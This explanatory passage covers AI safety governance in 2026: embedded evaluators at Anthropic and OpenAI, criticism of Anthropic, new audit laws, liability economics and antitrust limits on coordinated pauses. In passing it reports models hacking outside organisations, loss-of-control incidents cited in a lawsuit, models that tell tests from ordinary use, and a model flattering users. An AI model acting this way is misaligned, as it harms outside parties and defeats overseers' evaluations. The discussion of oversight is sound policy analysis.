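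He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside experts, called embedded evaluators, ongoing access like that of an employee. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Bank regulators sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did.

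Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators. No earlier practice had been copied so quickly. But he promised only to let them in, and the companies still had to settle what the evaluators could see and publish.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed their editorial independence. But according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said that it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

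Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describe Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

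| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people with company hardware and office space | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Data and models relevant to agreed claims and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Material that OpenAI withholds for security, technical or intellectual property reasons |
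| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions | Independent conclusions, but OpenAI can request that confidential evidence be left out |
| If the company removes something | METR can publicly question the redaction | Apollo can explain how it affects the conclusions |

Anthropic has come closer to what both companies promised. Apollo can speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, and it can publish what they say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. OpenAI did agree not to withhold data just because it was unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the work but doesn't think it fulfils Altman's pledge.

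Anthropic also limits evaluators' access, which it grants in three tiers. Only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing part of a report on chemical and biological risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Both companies choose their own evaluators, so an organisation that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

OpenAI may not have been following Anthropic's example. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the agreements to the White House accord of September, in which it had promised independent assessments of its safety controls. California sued the company in the same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control. Anthropic's pledge probably helped make embedded evaluators the obvious response, but OpenAI had other reasons to want some kind of outside check.

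### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

Anthropic drafted a federal AI bill for congressional offices that would have overridden parts of state law. After the draft leaked, the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin asked in October, in effect, what kind of company Anthropic was. He thought the bill would have made it extremely hard for the government to block a dangerous model. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply of Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said that the draft left out some of what the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the section on state law.

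thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces Calvin's nine charges. The first four concern speed. Anthropic was designing its own chips, had signed deals for $500 billion of computing, was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and reported that Claude now led 26 per cent of its AI development tasks. The next two were version 3.0 of its policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin said placed no binding limits on how Anthropic used models internally.

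The last three concerned what Anthropic had told others. Besides circulating the bill, it had written to Congress that its models' hacking of outside organisations was best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew. It had also said, after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

Amodei replied that much of what Calvin criticised followed from the race to the top, which works far better for a company at the frontier. In thezvi's summary, he treated the first four items as ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace, and defended the two policies as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. Constantin (2026) took the title *I take responsibility* from that admission.

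He then listed safety decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic far more than Calvin's examples had helped it. They included the delay to Mythos and the dispute with the Pentagon. He also described in detail the filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Anthropic sets them to catch almost all of these questions, so they also block many legitimate researchers, and competitors sometimes win customers by advertising more permissive models.

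The second-place remark is harder to defend by Amodei's own reasoning, because he wrote in a footnote to his November essay that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could give up some of its lead without losing all of its influence.

### A licence to compete

Critics can worry about the effects of Anthropic's commitment to safety even if they believe it is sincere. Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that the company's belief in this commitment gives it "license to aggressively favor its business" and even to challenge the American government.

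Thompson starts from the risk that open competitors will make the leading models interchangeable. Most of the profit would then go elsewhere, to chipmakers for now and eventually to whoever deals directly with users. A developer therefore has to keep releasing better models and hold on to its customers. Thompson raises the cynics' question of why Anthropic would call Mythos too dangerous for the public in April and sell a version of it in June. He thinks the cautious release may well have been justified and the later one made commercial sense, but he finds the way Anthropic justifies such choices to itself unusual.

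If Anthropic believes that the world is safer when it leads, almost anything that helps it lead can count as safety work, including buying more computers and dropping the pledge to pause. A company that sincerely holds this belief may not notice when it is putting profit first, whereas an insincere one would. The belief is also hard to test from outside, because the company would make many of the same decisions whether or not the belief was true.

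The best evidence against Thompson's reading is that Anthropic makes some decisions that weaken its position. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, even when they operate through other countries, and it keeps its strict biology filters although they irritate scientists. Neither policy does much to keep it in the lead. Anthropic could still benefit indirectly, for instance by keeping staff who care about its mission, and thezvi thinks circumstances partly forced its decisions in several of the cases Amodei listed.

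### Sacrifices that nobody copied

With his list, Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic never gives anything up. But a sacrifice contributes to a race to the top only if rivals follow, and they did in only some of his examples.

| What Anthropic did | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Supported SB 53 in California | The law applies to all large frontier developers |
| Held back Mythos and gave cyber defenders early access | OpenAI later restricted Astra's strongest cyber functions |
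| Published detailed risk reports | OpenAI has published some too, and Google occasionally |
| Set very strict biology filters | Some competitors advertise looser ones |
| Refused to sell to companies under Chinese control | No other frontier developer had followed, as far as Amodei knew |
| Campaigned for limits on chip exports to China | OpenAI stopped supporting them, according to thezvi |

Anthropic's biology filters are the most troubling case, because they protect people who never use Claude and because competitors have used them to sell their own products. Anthropic has kept the filters anyway, but its competitors haven't adopted them.

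When rivals did follow Anthropic's example, they were usually under other pressure too. SB 53 required them to, and OpenAI restricted Astra after a serious incident of its own. Amodei's theory allows for such pressure, since he counts public oversight among the ways good practices spread. But these cases mean that a company's example may affect rivals mainly by showing lawmakers what they can reasonably demand.

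In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving even that much to the companies. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed slowing down. A slower pace would suit the leader, whatever its motives. Amodei himself wrote in November that self-regulation by large technology companies was not a complete solution, and proposed that Congress make embedded evaluators compulsory.

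## Which rules would make safety pay?

Developers have been slowest to copy the safety practices that cost rivals the most sales, so lawmakers and economists have looked for rules that would change those costs. The right rule depends on why the market supplies too little of a given kind of safety. If buyers would pay for safety but can't see it, ratings and audits may help. If safety protects people who don't buy the product, the law can make developers pay for harm or meet a minimum standard. And if every developer would rather wait but fears that its rivals won't, they need a way to coordinate a delay.

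### What a rating could do

A rating could help a hospital compare how often two models leak data or give false answers. In the earlier example, buyers noticed only half the benefit they got from safety. A rating that revealed all of it would double the safety supplied. That would still be only three-fifths of the best level for society, because buyers wouldn't pay for the additional safety that protects outsiders, however clear the rating was.

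A rating for external safety would matter only if someone powerful insisted on it. For example, a government could refuse to buy models below a certain grade, or an insurer could charge the developers of those models more. But if a ranking of how well models resist misuse were public, attackers could use it to choose which model to try.

Ratings are also hard to keep accurate, because developers update their models every few months and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. And a single overall grade could let strong privacy make up for weak protection against cyberattacks.

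California considered something close to a rating. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill SB 813 would have created a commission to set minimum standards, plus advanced standards for systems that went well beyond the legal requirements. Developers that met the advanced standards could have advertised it. The final law includes neither the commission nor the two levels of standards.

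### What the new audit rules require

The rules that did pass concern audits, which check how a company manages risk and don't give its models a grade.

| Rule | Dates | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026, in force 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Requires a yearly independent audit |
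| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026, in force 1 January 2027, criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Auditors that want state recognition | Sets up a voluntary system for recognising expert auditors |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026 | AI auditors | Creates a state registry with standards for auditors |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Commits the companies to outside assessments, without penalties |

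Only the Illinois law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes further than the laws in California and New York, which require large developers to publish information and report incidents. Several bills in Congress would require audits nationally, but none had become law as of late November, according to Tam's legal summary *United States*.

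Illinois developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger, according to Illinois Senate Democrats. The auditor must check whether the developer is complying with the law and assess its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) says these are probably the controls that put the developer's own safety framework into practice. If so, this part of the audit will show whether a company did what it promised, and a company that promised little will find it easier to pass.

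The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the audit report, but it can first remove trade secrets and anything that might endanger security. Even the state's attorney general receives the redacted version.

The fines are small for the largest companies. Latham & Watkins (2026) put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $3 million in less than half an hour. A bad audit could cost such a company more than the fine by alarming its business customers.

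In California, SB 813 explicitly lets developers operate without an audit. The text posted on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. They may charge the developer market rates, but their fee can't depend on the result. AB 1405 adds standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

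These rules matter because auditors compete too. Suppose one auditor charges $5 million for a thorough inspection, while another charges $1 million and finds fewer problems. A developer that only needs a signature will choose the second. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that careful auditors need rules to protect them from careless competitors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the White House accord and asks who will audit the auditors. Both articles are by people who sell audits and would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out, but the accord does leave that question open. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it neither names auditors nor sets technical standards for their tests.

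### Making developers pay for harm

Audits don't change who pays when something goes wrong, but liability rules can. Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $2 billion cyberattack through its model from 3 to 1 per cent. The safeguard prevents an average of $40 million of harm a year, so society gains from it. A developer that pays for none of the damage has no financial reason to buy it. If the developer has to pay for all of it, the safeguard saves it $40 million a year in expected damages, so it will buy the safeguard even if no customer asks about it.

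| Situation | Expected damages that the safeguard saves the developer | Does the $30 million safeguard pay? |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | No |
| Full liability | $40 million | Yes |
| Full liability, but the developer has only $1 billion | $20 million | No |
| Full liability, but victims can prove the cause only half the time | $20 million | No |

In the third case, the developer can't lose more than it has, so it ignores half of the possible damage. This is most likely with small companies, including those that release open weights. But even Anthropic couldn't pay for the damage from a severe pandemic, and its shares would probably lose much of their value after one.

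Courts could correct the fourth case by doubling damages when victims do prove the cause, but higher damages don't help if the company can't pay them.

Proving which developer's model gave an attacker decisive help is likely to be difficult, because the attacker may use several models and each developer can say that the help came from another. Liability may even discourage developers from keeping records, since a company with no copy of the attacker's requests is harder to sue. Requiring them to keep records would help, but it would conflict with the privacy that business customers want.

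An audit can help a court decide whether a developer was careful. Under SB 813, a recognised audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm but doesn't settle the case. A developer may therefore choose to be audited to protect itself in court, while victims can still argue that the developer should have done more.

Liability doesn't remove the advantage of releasing first. Choi and colleagues, who worked out how much a developer should pay for harm, conclude that governments may also need direct rules against early release, such as the EU's AI Act. They also discuss work by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, which finds that a tax on risky AI may fail because the regulator doesn't know how dangerous the developer thinks its product is, and so can't be sure how the developer will respond. Guerreiro and his co-authors propose separate rules for testing a product and for releasing it to the public.

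American policy on AI liability is unsettled. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that a White House task force is considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. The task force's report is due around the start of February 2027, based on the 120-day deadline given in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

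### How a weak standard can make products less safe

Where liability fails, a minimum standard can still require safeguards in advance. But a weak standard may do harm if it applies only to the businesses that adapt AI models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier that trains a general model and a business that turns it into a product, such as a medical screening tool. The two companies first agree how to split the revenue. The supplier then decides how safe to make the model, and the business decides how much safety to add.

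In a simple version of their example, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, *s*, and the two companies share it equally. Each company's profit is

*s*/2 − (the safety it adds)².

Without regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, the point at which adding a little more would cost the company as much as the addition earned. The product's safety is therefore 0.5.

Now suppose the government requires the business to sell a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule can lower its safety to 0.49 by making it profitable for the supplier to add nothing. Without the rule, if the supplier added nothing, the business would still add only 0.25, and the supplier would lose a lot of revenue. With the rule, the business has to reach 0.49 on its own, and it complies because it still makes a tiny profit. The supplier then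 saves the whole cost of its safety work and gives up very little revenue.

| Rule | Supplier adds | Business adds | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Business's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Business must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Business must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Supplier must reach 0.5 and business 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

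In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and one slightly above 0.5 makes the product safer even though the supplier does almost nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every version of this simple model in which the two companies share revenue, some weak standard makes the product less safe. The range of harmful standards is wider when the supplier gets a larger share of the revenue.

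Standards for both companies can double the product's safety and raise both profits, as the last row shows. The companies couldn't reach this result by promising each other to add more safety, because once the supplier had added 0.5, the business could raise its profit from 0.25 to 0.313 by adding only 0.25. The supplier would expect this and add less too. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might be one reason companies ask for regulation.

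### Why Tsoy's model gives a different answer

Tsoy also models a supplier and the businesses that use its AI, but in his model a minimum standard never reduces safety. He attributes the difference to how Laufer and colleagues represent competition, bargaining and the cost of safety.

The cost of safety determines how a business reacts when the supplier does less. In the example above, the business adds 0.25 whatever the supplier does, so without a rule the supplier's cuts make the product less safe. In Tsoy's model, businesses pay a constant price per training example, so they make up whatever the supplier leaves out even without a rule. The supplier can therefore already leave the work to them, and a standard below the total they would choose gives it no new opportunity to do so.

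The timing of the bargaining matters too. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, the supplier has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much safety work to do. In Tsoy's model, the supplier trains its AI first and negotiates the fee afterwards, so it earns less if it leaves more work to the businesses. If the government then sets a standard for businesses above what they would choose, the supplier does at least as much training as before. A standard for the supplier doesn't reduce total safety either, though a very strict one could drive the supplier out of the market or stop businesses from using its AI.

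No one has yet tested either model against real companies' behaviour. Tsoy's assumptions seem to fit problems that more training examples can steadily reduce, such as toxic answers. The other model may fit better when each further improvement is harder to make than the last.

A weak standard is less likely to backfire for purely external safety. A supplier has no commercial reason to volunteer a safeguard that earns it nothing, so it has none to cut when a weak standard takes effect. But a developer that provides safeguards out of conviction could use a rule that applies to its customers as an excuse to stop. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by regulating the developer directly, as Illinois does. Few businesses could add good protection against biological misuse to someone else's model anyway.

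### When slowing down together is illegal

Developers that fear a race could agree to pause, but American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026) warns in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, that a joint pause could look like an agreement to restrict output, one of the main things the law is meant to prevent.

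In the earlier example, two racing companies with perfectly correlated risks each earned more if both waited. A cartel also raises its members' profits by holding back products. A court therefore can't tell from higher profits whether an agreement prevented a dangerous race or merely deprived customers of something useful.

An agreement to pause is also hard to keep. In the same example, a company would earn even more by releasing early while its rival waited, and a court wouldn't enforce an agreement that broke antitrust law. They would need some other way to catch cheating, such as outside evaluators with access to both companies.

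Sharing safety research is easier to defend because it doesn't require anyone to sell less. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for developers to work together, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents to each other and sharing computers for safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead thinks fear of antitrust law may have been the reason.

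A law on joint research already protects some collaboration by requiring courts to weigh its benefits and limiting damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But the law excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress extend it to pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. He adds that the antitrust authorities could act sooner by issuing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration in December 2024 and were working on new ones by July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

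### The charge that pacing is a cartel

When Amodei proposed in September 2026 that developers slow down together, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law to allow certain conversations about safety. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

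David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies and makers of open models more than established companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

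Four subscribers to AI services also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They say the companies agreed to slow AI development and thereby made paid subscriptions less valuable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The subscribers accept that development should slow for safety, but object to companies arranging it privately.

A slowdown that covers only the leading companies gives smaller rivals time to catch up, but expensive requirements for every company protect established ones because they hurt newcomers most. This is one reason to exempt small companies, as the Illinois revenue threshold does. The leaders also show little sign so far of holding back together. Anthropic and OpenAI released new flagship models eight days apart in November.

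Companies that cooperate on safety can also agree not to exceed the minimum. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that wrote a common safety standard could likewise agree not to exceed it, and none of them would then gain customers by being safer than the others.

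American officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, saying that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the companies didn't need an exemption just to talk about safety.

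Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, took a milder view, saying that existing law left room for cooperation on safety and that any developer with a concern "would get a meeting". Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that he alluded to a 2014 policy that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That policy doesn't clearly cover agreements about the pace of development or release dates, the kind that would slow a race. The department is reportedly considering new guidance, but in mid-November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking experts whether such agreements needed special protection.

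A law could avoid much of this problem. If Congress required every frontier developer to test its models for two months before release, no company would need its rivals' agreement to wait, and none could get ahead by releasing sooner.

### Fewer developers, or a public one

A government could also change how many developers are in the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidating the industry's resources in fewer companies can sometimes improve welfare, as can adding a cautious public developer. In their model of a race to build AGI, mergers would shift some effort from speed back to safety.

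Polborn's earlier model, in which the developer with the loosest restrictions endangers everyone, suggests the opposite. A merger might therefore make a race to build AGI safer while weakening safeguards on the models people already use.

Consolidation would also leave customers with fewer models to choose from, and they would probably pay more. A company with no close rival would lose fewer customers if it neglected user-facing safety or flattered its users. If most hospitals and banks relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all at once.

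A public developer could instead add to people's choices. It could sell a careful model at cost and accept delays that a private company's investors might not. But private developers might speed up to stay ahead of it, and large subsidies could let it drive out companies that served some users better.

A public developer would also be expensive, since Anthropic alone has committed about $900 billion, mostly to computing. Public ownership doesn't guarantee caution, either. When the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the government wanted fewer restrictions. A public developer would need some independence from the agencies that wanted to use its models, or it could come under the same pressure to loosen its safeguards.
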